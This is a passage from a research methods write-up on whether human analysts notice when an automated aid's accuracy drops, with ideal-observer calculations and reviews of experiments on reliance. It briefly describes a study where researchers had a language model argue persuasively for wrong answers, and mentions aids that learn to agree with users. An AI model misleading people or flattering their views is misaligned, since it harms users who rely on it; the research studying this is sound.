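| 80% | 74% | 56% | 40 |
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 19 |
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 10 |

An analyst at chance can learn nothing from agreement because a guess is as likely to match a wrong recommendation as a correct one. With *h* = 0.5, the formula gives *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)/2, which is one half whatever the aid's accuracy. Every item then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so adding items provides no more information. The analysts who most need an aid are therefore the least able to notice when it fails. At the other end of the table, an analyst who is always right needs no feedback, because every disagreement is an error by the aid.

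Agreement between the aid and the analyst can also be misleading. When their errors overlap fully, agreement rises as the aid gets worse, so an observer who assumed the errors were independent would conclude that the aid had improved.

### Not knowing when or how far accuracy fell

Both figures, 10 items and 98, are too low for an analyst, because the observer in these calculations knows when the drop would have happened and only has to decide whether it did. An analyst doesn't know that any drop would come at item 41. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance of no drop, and that otherwise a drop is equally likely at each of the 80 items. A drop at item 41 is then initially 80 times less likely than no drop. For it to end up 20 times more likely, the evidence must favor it by 1,600 to 1, which takes about 24 items with feedback and about 240 without.

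That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the analyst only has to realise that the aid got worse around item 41, and a drop at item 39 or 43 would explain the results nearly as well. This observer would realistically need between 10 and 24 items to notice the drop with feedback, and between 98 and 240 without it.

The analyst also has to work out how accurate the aid was to begin with. With feedback, 40 items give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points. Without feedback, the analyst has to infer the aid's accuracy from agreement, by rearranging the formula:

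*a* = (agreement − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1).

For an analyst who is right 70% of the time, this estimate of the aid's accuracy has a standard error of about 19 points after 40 items, which is barely enough to distinguish a 90% aid from a 70% one. The estimate is also biased if the analyst misjudges their own accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 80% would take 66% agreement to mean that the aid is 77% accurate, and would partly blame the aid for their own mistakes.

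### What confidence adds

Analysts usually have more evidence of the aid's accuracy than a count of disagreements. If the aid labels a vehicle civilian when the photograph plainly shows a tank, that one item is almost as informative as feedback, while a disagreement about a blurred shape under trees provides very little evidence.

In the earlier example, the analyst is right on 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% of the images in four equal groups. If the analyst knows which group each image belongs to, and the aid is equally accurate on all four, the average number of items needed to reach 20 to 1 falls from 98 to about 67. If the analyst is instead certain, and right, on 40% of the images and guesses on the rest, the average falls to about 24, although the analyst's overall accuracy is still 70%.

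This help depends on the aid making some of its new errors on images the analyst finds easy. The schedule in the running example ensures this by splitting errors evenly between easier and harder images. If the aid got worse only on the hardest images, an analyst without feedback would see almost no sign of the drop.

People seem to treat errors on easy items as more revealing. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after a hard one. This reaction partly makes sense when people get no feedback, because errors on easy items are the ones they can be sure about. When they do get feedback, it makes sense only if failing on an easy item predicts more failures elsewhere, which is often true of a person but may not be of software.

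How soon people notice a drop in accuracy probably depends jointly on how many items they have seen and how visible the errors are. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examined users' sensitivity and calibration in estimating an automated aid's accuracy as their exposure to the aid and the saliency of its errors varied. Estimates can be sensitive to a change but poorly calibrated. For example, an analyst whose estimate falls from 70% to 40% when accuracy falls from 90% to 60% has tracked the full 30-point drop, but both estimates are 20 points too low.

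People often underestimate an aid's accuracy, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, possibly because they expect machines to be perfect and overreact to their errors. An experimenter should therefore look at the change in an analyst's estimate as well as its level. An analyst who already thinks a 90% accurate aid is right 65% of the time can have a nearly correct estimate after the aid's accuracy drops, without having noticed the drop.

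### Estimates in the ship-classification experiments

The best evidence on how fast people learn about changes in an aid's accuracy comes from three ship-classification experiments. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues reported two of them in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022), and the same group reported the third in another paper. Each student used a set of rules to sort a highlighted vessel into one of six types and rated their confidence. They then saw the aid's recommendation, which they could accept or reject.

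Afterwards the screen showed the correct answer, the student's answer and the aid's. The student then used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. Most earlier studies had asked for such estimates only after blocks of many items, so they couldn't show how people react to a single error.

The three experiments had eight conditions between them, with a different group of students in each.

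| Experiment | Items | Aid accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% for 40 items, then 75% |
| | | 60% for 40 items, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout |
| | | 95% and 55% alternately, changing every 40 items |
| | | 55% and 95% alternately, changing every 40 items |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 items, 70% for 40, then 90% |
| | | 90% for 40 items, 50% for 40, then 90% |
| | | 90% for 40 items, 30% for 40, then 90% |

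Students in the third experiment started with a correct figure because the instructions gave the aid's accuracy as 90%, based on its past performance.

Students' estimates lagged behind the aid's true accuracy, and after a poor phase they also stayed lower when the aid was good again. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because students were asked on the slider about the next item, and someone who has seen an aid fail once without warning may reasonably allow for another failure.

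The students also gave too much weight to the latest outcome. Their estimates dropped after an error and rose after a correct recommendation by more than one result could justify. The estimates should have moved slightly in the opposite direction, because each run of eight or ten vessels contained a fixed number of errors. An error therefore made the next recommendation a little more likely to be correct. Few people would work that out, and in many real settings recent performance is the better guide.

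Hutchinson and colleagues also recorded whether students accepted the aid's advice. Students accepted it more often when their estimate of the aid's accuracy exceeded their confidence in their own classification, which is when an ideal user would accept it. But experiencing low accuracy made students' estimates diverge from their acceptance rates, so an experimenter can't substitute one measure for the other, especially just after a drop in accuracy.

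### Models of how people learn

The average estimate could fall gradually because everyone adjusts slowly, or because different people change their minds suddenly at different times. The learning models that Strickland and colleagues fitted to each student help distinguish these possibilities.

The simplest learner weights all the aid's successes and failures equally. By the end of the running example, this learner would have seen 60 correct recommendations out of 80 and would estimate the aid's accuracy at about 75%, although the actual accuracy had been 60% for the last 40 items. Equal weighting is the right way to estimate an accuracy that never changes, but after a long good record, the estimate falls very slowly when accuracy drops.

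A *delta rule* corrects the estimate after each item by a fixed fraction of the error in the last prediction:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.03 and an estimate of 90%, one error lowers the estimate to 87.3% and one correct recommendation raises it to 90.3%. Old results gradually lose their influence, so this learner can follow a change in the aid's accuracy.

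Other models assume that people rely on a few memories. In one, a person recalls a single past item, usually a recent one, and answers accordingly. In another, they use either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes so far. In a third, they look for earlier moments when the aid had just produced the same sequence of hits and misses, and predict whatever came next.

The "if it ain't broke, don't fix it" model is closer to the ideal observer. In this model, the learner keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then decides whether a change has occurred and re-estimates the aid's accuracy from the items since that change. The learner can also cancel a change it previously accepted. Its estimates stay flat for long stretches and move in steps.

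Finally, a baseline model assumes no learning at all. The student has one fixed opinion of the aid, and everything else is noise.

### A slow learner and a fast one

The model that fitted best overall combines two delta rules, one with a low learning rate and one with a high rate. In this model, the person normally reports the slow rule's estimate, but switches to the fast rule's estimate when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed.

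In the condition where the aid's accuracy started at 95% and alternated with 55%, the learning rates averaged 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold averaged 30 points. Suppose both of an analyst's estimates are at 90%, and the aid makes two errors and then gets one right.

| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
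| Error | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| Correct | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

The reported estimate falls sharply after the second error and almost recovers one item later. An experimenter who asked only after the second error would conclude that the analyst had noticed a drop, but would have concluded the opposite by waiting one more item. Asking for several estimates spread over the end of a phase is much more reliable than asking for one, although repeated asking may make people pay more attention.

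A single delta rule fitted less well because a learning rate high enough to reproduce the sharp reaction to the latest outcome was too high to reproduce the slow drift over the phase. Strickland and colleagues compared the models using a score that improves with fit and worsens with extra parameters. The two-learner model had the best total score in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, a model based on recalling single items scored better, but only because one student responded unusually.

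The lag comes from how slowly the slow learner updates its estimate. After *n* items, on average (1 − α)ⁿ of the gap between the estimate and the true accuracy remains, where α is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.03, 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of the gap remains after 40 items. In the running example, the estimate falls from 90% to about 69% by the end of the second phase, when the true accuracy is 60%. After ten items it has fallen only to 82%, although the ideal observer already has evidence of about 20 to 1 that accuracy has dropped.

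The analyst in the example is right 70% of the time alone. If they follow the aid whenever they think it is more accurate than they are, they will keep following it for about 36 of the 40 items after the drop, even though their estimate of its accuracy is falling throughout. Almost all of their reliance in that phase would look excessive by the benchmark because they learn slowly that the aid has become less accurate.

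The average slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the conditions. Over 40 items, a rate of 0.01 closes a third of the gap and a rate of 0.04 closes about four fifths. The experimenter should therefore plan for estimates to have moved by very different amounts by the end of a phase. A second phase of 60 or 80 items would give a clearer result than one of 40.

### Students who seemed not to learn

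The two-learner model had the best total score, but other models fitted many students better. Among students with one clear best-fitting model, either the two-learner model or the single delta rule fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. The step-by-step model fitted others best. Equal weighting of all past results fitted best for no more than 9% in any condition.

The no-learning model's share was highest, at 47%, where the drop was smallest. The ideal-observer calculation gives some idea of how much evidence each group in the third experiment had.

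| Drop | Items an ideal observer needs for 20 to 1, with feedback | Students best described by no learning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 47% |
| 90% to 50% | 6 | 26% |
| 90% to 30% | 3 | 4% |

The paper's text gives 7% as the lowest share in any condition, but its table gives 4% for the largest drop. An ideal observer could have detected even the smallest drop halfway through the 40-item phase, so a shortage of evidence doesn't fully explain why nearly half of these students looked as if they had learned nothing.

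Some of the 47% who seemed to ignore the drop were probably learning slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01, the average slow rate in that condition, an estimate would fall by only about 7 points during the phase, and the estimates varied randomly by about 11 points. When the change is that small relative to the noise, the no-learning model fits almost as well and has the advantage of fewer parameters. The percentages are also imprecise, because only around 20 students were clearly classified in each of these conditions.

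Besides getting feedback, these students had two advantages over most analysts. They had nothing else to do, and they had to think about the aid's accuracy each time they moved the slider. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people with several tasks may stop tracking an aid's performance when they are busy and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. But the slider may also have put the students at a disadvantage by pulling their answers towards the middle, because it returned to 50% before every estimate. The main conclusions held when the researchers allowed for biases of this kind.

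Even with feedback, some measures may not follow the aid's accuracy, as the trust ratings in the follow-up by Holland and Neyedli showed. This doesn't contradict the ship-classification results, because participants in the follow-up rated their trust, while those in the ship-classification experiments estimated the probability of a correct answer. People can know roughly how often an aid is right without their trust ratings reflecting it.

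### Advisers that argue their case

An aid that writes prose gives the analyst more to judge than one that only gives a recommendation. Its prose can contradict itself or include a claim the analyst knows is false, but it can also persuade the analyst to abandon a correct answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust to a language model's accuracy over several conversations.

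Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in.

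In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of those whose model had always been right, 80% of those whose model had been right half the time, and 61% of those whose model had never been right. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who were not told the correct answers. The model persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, respectively, so its record made no detectable difference.

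Because those two experiments ran at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It dropped the half-right model. In the last conversation, the model argued against the correct answer the student had been most confident about. The model persuaded the following shares of the students who had full conversations.

| | Model previously always right | Model previously never right |
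|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the students relied much more on the model that had been helpful. Without feedback, they relied more on the unhelpful one (48% versus 38%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Other students in the same experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, which is closer to the aid in the running example. Feedback mattered for them too. They followed the hint in 25% of cases after a good record and 6% after a bad one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

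Reliance also started high. In the first experiment, the always-right model persuaded 80% of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth, while the share persuaded by the never-right model fell from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting such a model and lose trust when they see it fail. If analysts do the same, a long accurate phase may add little to their reliance, and most of the change in reliance during an experiment will come after accuracy drops.

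In these experiments, the model's accuracy varied between groups, and each person had experienced only one level before the final conversation. The results therefore show that people who get feedback can tell a good adviser from a bad one, but not how soon they notice that a good adviser has become a bad one.

The other limit concerns the groups without feedback. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the four opening questions so that each student had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. The model agreed with the student on two and disagreed on two, whatever its accuracy. As with an analyst at chance, even an ideal observer could have learned nothing about the model's accuracy by counting agreements. The students' confidence didn't help either, since it averaged 93% in the second experiment on questions they got right half the time. The finding that students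 didn't adjust without feedback is solid for this situation, but analysts who are right 70% of the time can learn a little from how often the aid agrees with them.

When the model disagreed with students during the opening conversations of the second experiment, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was never right. The students seem to have resisted individual false arguments without relying less on the model's next argument. Jones and colleagues favour this interpretation because the gap was already present in the first conversation. In the third experiment, however, the gap was undetectable at first and grew later, so participants may also have learned something about the model itself.

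Afterwards, the students in the second experiment who had used the always-right model rated the frequency of its errors at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for each of the other two groups. The groups' opinions therefore differed slightly, even though their behaviour in the last conversation didn't.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

Earlier research on human advisers was more encouraging. Jones and colleagues describe two studies in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without being told the correct answers. In the first (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants estimated the years of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range around it.

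An adviser's accuracy is easier to judge from numerical estimates than from choices between two options. Someone who doesn't know exactly when the US constitution was signed still knows that 1450 is absurd, and an adviser who gives a range of 900 years is admitting ignorance. An estimate of 1778 might also remind the participant of something that confirms it is about right. An aid that can only answer "military" or "civilian" can't be wrong by a large margin, so its errors are harder to spot. If analysts estimate quantities, such as the number of vehicles at a base, they may notice a drop in accuracy sooner than the figure of 98 items suggests.

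In the second study (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2021), people placed more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. Judging advisers this way works when the answers they agree on tend to be right, because a good adviser will then agree confidently more often than a bad one. It fails for someone who is usually wrong, and it leads users to place more trust in an aid that has learned to agree with them. It also requires the aid to express confidence, which the aid in the running example doesn't do.

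### Choosing how much feedback to give

The experimenter can give feedback on only some of the items. This may be closer to analysts' normal work, since they eventually find out whether some of their judgments were right. If analysts learned the correct answer on a random quarter of items, and saw only whether the aid agreed with them on the rest, the ideal observer would need about 30 items to reach 20-to-1 evidence of a drop. With feedback on one item in ten, it would need about 51, compared with 98 without feedback.

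The random choice of which answers to reveal matters because, if mostly easy questions resolve and the aid still answers those well, partial feedback will reassure the analyst while the aid fails on other questions. An experimenter can imitate this by revealing mostly the answers to easy questions, but would then be testing whether analysts recognize that the record is unrepresentative.

For the running example, the best addition is a group of 20 analysts who follow the same schedule as the drop group but receive feedback after every item. The phone-screen experiment that Tan and colleagues analysed can't replace this group, because its participants were watching for a decline. If the analysts with feedback rely less on the aid after the drop and those without feedback don't, those without feedback probably lacked evidence of the drop rather than willingness to change. The experimenter should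 also run a second group with feedback whose aid stays at 90% accuracy, because seeing the correct answers could change how much analysts rely on an aid even if its accuracy is constant.

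## What it means when an analyst does not notice a drop

Suppose the analyst in the running example finishes all 80 items and says the aid was about as good at the end as at the start. Saying that the analyst relied on it badly could mean either that their reliance was wrong for an aid that had become 60% accurate or that they had evidence of the drop and neglected it.

The first claim compares the analyst's behaviour with the benchmark, regardless of what they knew. An analyst who is right 70% of the time alone and always follows the aid can expect 24 correct answers after the drop instead of 28, however reasonable they were to follow it. The second claim compares what the analyst concluded with what they could have concluded from the same screen. Without feedback, even an ideal observer has weak evidence of the drop by item 80, so the analyst may have missed it without neglecting anything,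 even though following the aid lowered their expected score by four.

An analyst's failure to notice a drop doesn't establish even the first claim. If the aid's accuracy falls only from 90% to 80%, an analyst who doesn't notice is generally still right to follow it.

An agency needs to know whether analysts lacked evidence of the drop or saw the aid's errors and ignored them, because the remedies differ. Analysts who lacked evidence need more of it, such as a regular report of how the aid did on questions whose answers are now known. Training them to be more sceptical could make them reject good recommendations along with bad ones. That training makes more sense for analysts who ignored errors they saw.

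### Noticing and adjusting

Noticing is a change in what the analyst believes about the aid, and adjusting is a change in how much they rely on it. Either can happen without the other. The table shows five hypothetical analysts, each of whom is right 70% of the time without the aid. The expected scores assume that when analysts disagree with the aid, whether they switch to its answer does not depend on the item.

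| Case | Analyst's estimate of aid accuracy | Switch rate | Expected correct, items 1–40 | Expected correct, items 41–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed and adjusted | 88%, then 62% | 90%, then 10% | 35.2 | 27.6 |
| Noticed but not adjusted | 88%, then 62% | 90% throughout | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| Adjusted without noticing | 85% throughout | 90%, then 30% | 35.2 | 26.8 |
| Neither | 85% throughout | 90% throughout | 35.2 | 24.4 |
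| Neither, and always distrustful | 50% throughout | 5% throughout | 28.4 | 27.8 |

An analyst who notices the drop and adjusts might see feedback on several errors, lower their estimate of the aid's accuracy and start trusting their own reading of the images. The ship-classification students behaved somewhat like this on average.

Someone who notices the drop may keep accepting recommendations because they are tired, or because they have also lost confidence in themselves. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found signs of the second when people solved chess puzzles with suggestions from an AI. Participants' confidence in themselves, not in the AI, drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. They also tended to blame themselves for bad results that came from the AI. A player who followed a bad suggestion could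 therefore lose confidence in their own play and rely on the AI even more.

The experimenters varied the AI's accuracy but not the players' self-confidence, so it is less certain that low self-confidence caused the acceptances. The pattern also may not generalize. *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, from a related project, reports that both kinds of confidence affected designers' acceptance, in opposite directions.

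An analyst can adjust to a drop in the aid's accuracy without noticing it, by judging each recommendation on its merits. If the aid starts to label obvious tanks as civilian, they will reject those labels even if they never consider how often the aid is wrong. The blue-and-orange experiment by Holland and colleagues is a possible example, because switching followed the aid's accuracy while trust ratings stayed flat. It is a weak example, since a trust rating doesn't measure whether someone noticed a change in the aid, and much of the difference in switching could have come from the changing mix of good and bad advice.

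The follow-up by Holland and Neyedli may be an example of the fourth case. Trust again did not track the aid's accuracy, this time with feedback, but Holland and Neyedli did not report how often people switched or whether participants thought the aid had changed.

The distrustful analyst in the last row is the easiest to misjudge. They have the highest expected score of the five after the drop but by far the lowest over the whole session. An experimenter who tested them only with the 60% aid would think they judged it very well, although they would treat any aid the same way. The 90% phase reveals this, because there they get nearly seven fewer answers right than each of the other four analysts. An analyst who accepts everything, by contrast, looks well calibrated until the drop.

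These categories help in thinking about what could be happening, but an experimenter shouldn't use them to label individual analysts. One person's switch rate over 40 items is too noisy for that, and reports of noticing are also noisy. Averages for the drop group and the constant group are much safer to use.

### Ways to ask whether an analyst noticed

The experimenter can ask for estimates during the session, provide a button for reporting a change, or wait and ask questions at the end.

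Running estimates of the aid's accuracy show the direction, size and timing of a change in an analyst's belief, but they depend on the exact wording of the question. If the experimenter asks after item 80 how accurate the aid is, an analyst who averages over the whole session should say 75%, and one who thinks only about the second half should say 60%. Both answers are correct. Asking about the last 20 items removes the ambiguity.

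Analysts also learn from every such question that the aid's accuracy is worth watching. An analyst who has to give a percentage after each item will probably keep some sort of tally, which few people do at work.

The way people enter their estimates can also distort them. If a slider stays where the analyst left it, reporting no change takes no effort, so small changes in belief may go unreported until they add up to a large one. Strickland and colleagues cite research suggesting that this difference in effort caused sudden jumps in people's estimates in some older experiments. If the slider instead returns to the middle, a bored participant can leave it at 50%. The researchers excluded 20 of the 260 students in the ship-classification experiments because their answers, such as long runs of 0%, 50% or 100%, suggested they weren't engaged. Typing a number into an empty box would avoid both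 problems but add a few seconds per answer.

A button for reporting change gives the most precise timing, but analysts who are given one know that a change is possible, so it measures how well they detect a drop when they are looking for one. Analysts also differ in how sure they want to be before pressing. One who presses on a vague suspicion will look quicker than one who waits until nearly certain, even if both have the same opinion of the aid. Paying for correct reports and charging for false ones would give everyone a similar reason to wait, but it would make them even more watchful.

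Asking analysts after the task whether they noticed a drop can't affect their reliance, because the experimenter has already recorded it. But their answers depend on memory, and the questions can be leading. An analyst who had no thoughts about the aid may say yes to "Did the software get worse?" because they assume there was a reason for asking. An analyst may also realize only when asked that the later items had seemed odd, which is different from noticing during the task.

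*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) combined two of these methods. Between rounds, participants estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage and were told not to count its correct and incorrect answers. After the last round, they rated on a five-point scale how much they thought the accuracy had changed.

Asking analysts whether the software got better or worse can suggest to them that it changed, but the experimenter can limit this effect by asking that question last. The analyst first describes in their own words how the software performed, then estimates its accuracy as a percentage for each half of the session, and finally says whether it got better, got worse or stayed the same. An analyst who mentions a decline in the open answer probably noticed one, while an analyst who reports it only when offered the choice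 may be guessing. The procedure works only once per person, because anyone who has answered the last question will watch for a change next time.

For the running example, questions at the end are the best main measure. Estimates at the existing breaks after items 20 and 60 would help show when analysts notice the drop, but the experimenter should collect them from a separate group of analysts on the drop schedule. If that group's switch rate falls more than the original drop group's, asking for estimates probably made the analysts more vigilant. The experimenter should not ask for an estimate right after item 40, because the question would mark the exact point where the aid's accuracy changes.

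### Counting reports of changes that didn't happen

Suppose 9 of the 20 analysts in the drop group say afterwards that the aid got worse, and 6 of the 20 in the constant group say the same. Many of the nine would probably have said so without a drop, so the detection rate is probably lower than 45%.

A simple correction assumes that some analysts report a decline whatever happens and that the rest report one only if they detect it. Let *F* be the share of the constant group who report a decline and *R* the share of the drop group who do. The share who detected the drop, among those who wouldn't have reported a decline anyway, is

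(*R* − *F*) / (1 − *F*),

which here is 0.15/0.70, or 21%. Even that figure is shaky. The 15-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 15 points, so these results are compatible with no detection at all. A firm conclusion would need far more than 20 analysts per group.

The control group must also start with the same aid accuracy as the drop group. In the phone-screen experiment, false reports were more than three times as likely when the aid started at 75% as when it started at 90%. An experimenter who used the false-report rate from the 90% condition for an aid that started at 75% would count many false reports as detections.

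People can falsely report a change in accuracy more often than they correctly report none. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality. The arm sorted coloured objects into two bins, one object every four seconds, and put 25%, 50% or 75% of them in the correct bin. Students pressed a button when they felt they understood how accurate the arm was. At that moment, its accuracy either stayed the same or changed to one of the other two levels.

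The students pressed again as soon as they noticed a change, and once more when they felt confident about the new level. Then they said whether accuracy had gone up or down. At each of these points they could instead say that nothing had changed. Every student saw each of the nine combinations of starting and final accuracy three times, plus ten extra runs at random accuracy levels that made the three main levels harder to learn.

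| Change in the robot's accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 25 points, up or down | 48% |
| 50 points, up or down | 67% |

When nothing had changed, the students reported a change 64% of the time. They were right more often when the change was larger, but they didn't react sooner. The median time to the first press was 16.3 seconds when accuracy stayed the same, 16.4 seconds after a rise and 15.4 seconds after a drop. Because the students pressed about as quickly without a change as with one, an experimenter who had run only the changing conditions might have wrongly concluded that people detect a change within four or five observations.

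An answer counted as correct only if it also gave the right direction. If the students had reported a change 64% of the time whatever the robot did, and guessed the direction at random, they would have been right in 32% of the runs with a change. The actual figures of 48% and 67% suggest that they picked up some information about the changes.

Students often answered before they had enough evidence. The median student said they understood the robot's new accuracy level after five to seven observations, depending on the condition. The table compares the students' answers with those of an observer who knows the robot starts at 75% accuracy, watches it sort five objects, and reports a drop if three or fewer go in the right bin.

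| Final accuracy | Correct with the five-object rule | Correct answers from students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98% | 70% |
| 50% | 81% | 54% |
| 75% (no change) | 63% | 40% |

Five objects are too few to judge reliably whether accuracy has dropped, because even a sensible rule reports a drop in 37% of the runs where nothing changed. The students did worse than the rule, but not all of that gap is bad judgment, because they had to learn the starting accuracy for themselves. Furuya and colleagues make a similar comparison. Their 98% for the drop from 75% to 25% comes from the same three-out-of-five rule, but for runs with no change they calculate the chance of one exact count, such as 31% for five successes out of seven when the robot stays at 75%. That isn't how often the three-out-of-five rule would correctly report no change. Students who took longer to answer tended to be right more often,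 which is consistent with haste being part of the problem.

The 64% figure isn't a forecast for intelligence analysts. The accuracy changed in two thirds of the main runs, so a student who expected a change every time would usually have been right. The students also knew they were looking for changes, saw whether every object went in the right bin, and had no recommendation to accept or reject. The experiment measured whether they noticed changes when they were paying close attention and had full information, and it didn't directly measure reliance. It does show how misleading reports of change can be when a study has no condition in which nothing changes.

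### Why worse answers don't measure reliance

An experimenter who distrusts self-reports might look at performance instead. But the chess experiment shows why a large decline in the quality of an analyst's final answers after a drop doesn't prove that the analyst relied on the aid too much.

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of a chess experiment and its public data. A hundred people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether it was advantageous. Then they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on five-point scales. A good suggestion was a chess engine's best move, and a bad one was its seventh-best, which always put the player at a disadvantage. For 50 people, 80% of suggestions were good in the first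 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. For the other 50, the percentages were reversed.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed these data to see how much of their performance people keep when an AI's advice gets worse. In the group whose AI deteriorated, the share of advantageous final moves was as follows.

| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Advantageous final moves |
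|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The moves people chose before seeing a suggestion showed no matching change (*p* = .67 for the difference between the groups). This is evidence against the last ten puzzles being harder or people getting tired. The AI's bad suggestions almost certainly caused most of the fall.

They would have caused a fall even if participants had treated the AI in exactly the same way throughout. Suppose people make a good final move 86% of the time after a good suggestion and 5% of the time after a bad one, both before and after the change. Their expected performance is

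0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 5% = 70% before, and

0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 5% = 21% after.

These rates are hypothetical, but they reproduce the observed fall almost exactly with no change in reliance. The fall therefore can't show whether people began to resist the AI, kept following it or followed it more.

The rise from 20.8% to 32.8% may be partial adaptation, as Liu reads it, but it could also come from an uneven spread of good suggestions. With these same rates, one extra good suggestion among five puzzles would raise performance by 16 points, more than the observed 12. Two good suggestions in ten puzzles can easily fall unevenly between the first five and the last five, so anyone analyzing the data should check the split before attributing the rise to adaptation.

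In Holland and colleagues' experiment, too, people's scores followed the aid's accuracy far more closely than their reliance did. The aid's changing accuracy (the interaction between group and block) explained about 27% of the relevant variation in final performance but only 7% of it in switching.

Comparing performance with an earlier phase creates another problem, because the earlier score includes the aid's help. Three analysts from the running example show this.

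| Analyst | Expected correct, items 1–40 | Expected correct, items 41–80 | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the aid, then ignores it after the drop | 36 | 28 | 78% |
| Always follows the aid | 36 | 24 | 67% |
| Never follows the aid | 28 | 28 | 100% |

The first analyst relies on the aid as well as anyone could without item-by-item confidence, yet appears to lose a fifth of their performance. The third never benefits from the aid and gets a perfect score. Using unaided accuracy as the baseline would remove the first analyst's penalty, but the two would still get the same score.

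Liu recognises this weakness and recommends reporting how people do with good advice as well as bad. Other data in the paper show that the risk is real. In an experiment with 244 people judging art, those who kept more correct answers when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (correlation −0.42). In another, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology lost only 7 percentage points to misleading advice, compared with 17 in the art experiment. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art judges. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the specialists may have seemed to resist bad advice in large part because they seldom took any advice.

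First answers are also needed to show how much the advice changed accuracy. In a trip-planning experiment that Liu also re-analysed, final accuracy on items with misleading advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six conditions. Most of those differences existed before anyone saw the advice, so final accuracy alone exaggerated how much more easily people were misled in some conditions than in others.

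*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* is a preprint by a single author, who inspected the datasets while developing the method. Its numbers are useful for illustrating the problem, but independent researchers should reproduce them before anyone treats them as settled. The chess experiment had no control group whose AI's accuracy stayed constant. Comparing the groups that saw opposite orders cancels changes that affect both equally, but it can't show how much each group's behaviour changed because of its own AI.

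The public chess data would support a better test. They include each player's first move, the AI's suggestion and the final move, so a researcher could calculate how often people accepted good and bad suggestions before and after the AI's accuracy changed. Players' ratings of the AI after every puzzle could serve as a rough measure of whether they noticed the change. But without a comparison group whose AI stayed equally accurate, the researcher couldn't tell how many players would have lowered their ratings anyway.

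Players in that experiment learned only whether the move they played was good. Several moves in a position can be good or bad, so a player who rejected the AI's suggestion didn't learn whether that suggestion was good. Someone who already distrusted the AI therefore saw less of its record and had less chance to discover that it had improved or got worse. This problem doesn't arise in the running example when analysts get feedback, because each item has only two possible answers and knowing the correct one reveals whether the aid was right.

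### What the conclusion requires

Before concluding that an analyst who missed a drop relied badly on the aid, the experimenter should check four things.

1. The analyst could have detected the drop from what they saw.
2. The drop crossed the point at which reliance should change.
3. The analyst's reliance stayed off the benchmark afterwards.
4. The experimenter compared reports of noticing with those of people whose aid hadn't changed.

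The second and third conditions are enough to show that reliance was wrong for the aid's new accuracy, but all four are needed to show that analysts neglected evidence.

To check the first condition, the experimenter runs the ideal observer on the sequence of items each analyst saw, using only the outcomes that appeared on that analyst's screen. An average for the whole design is not enough when feedback depends on people's choices, as it did in the chess puzzles. The second condition depends on each analyst's own accuracy. An analyst who is right only 55% of the time without the aid should keep following it after its accuracy falls to 60%, and may look inattentive for doing so.

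The third condition requires the switch rate, or separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, not just the final score. The fourth requires a control group that matches the drop group in everything but the drop. If the drop group gets feedback, the control group needs it too, because seeing the aid's errors may itself prompt people to say it has got worse.

In the running example, the checks come out differently with and without feedback.

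| Condition | Without feedback | With feedback after every item |
|---|---|---|
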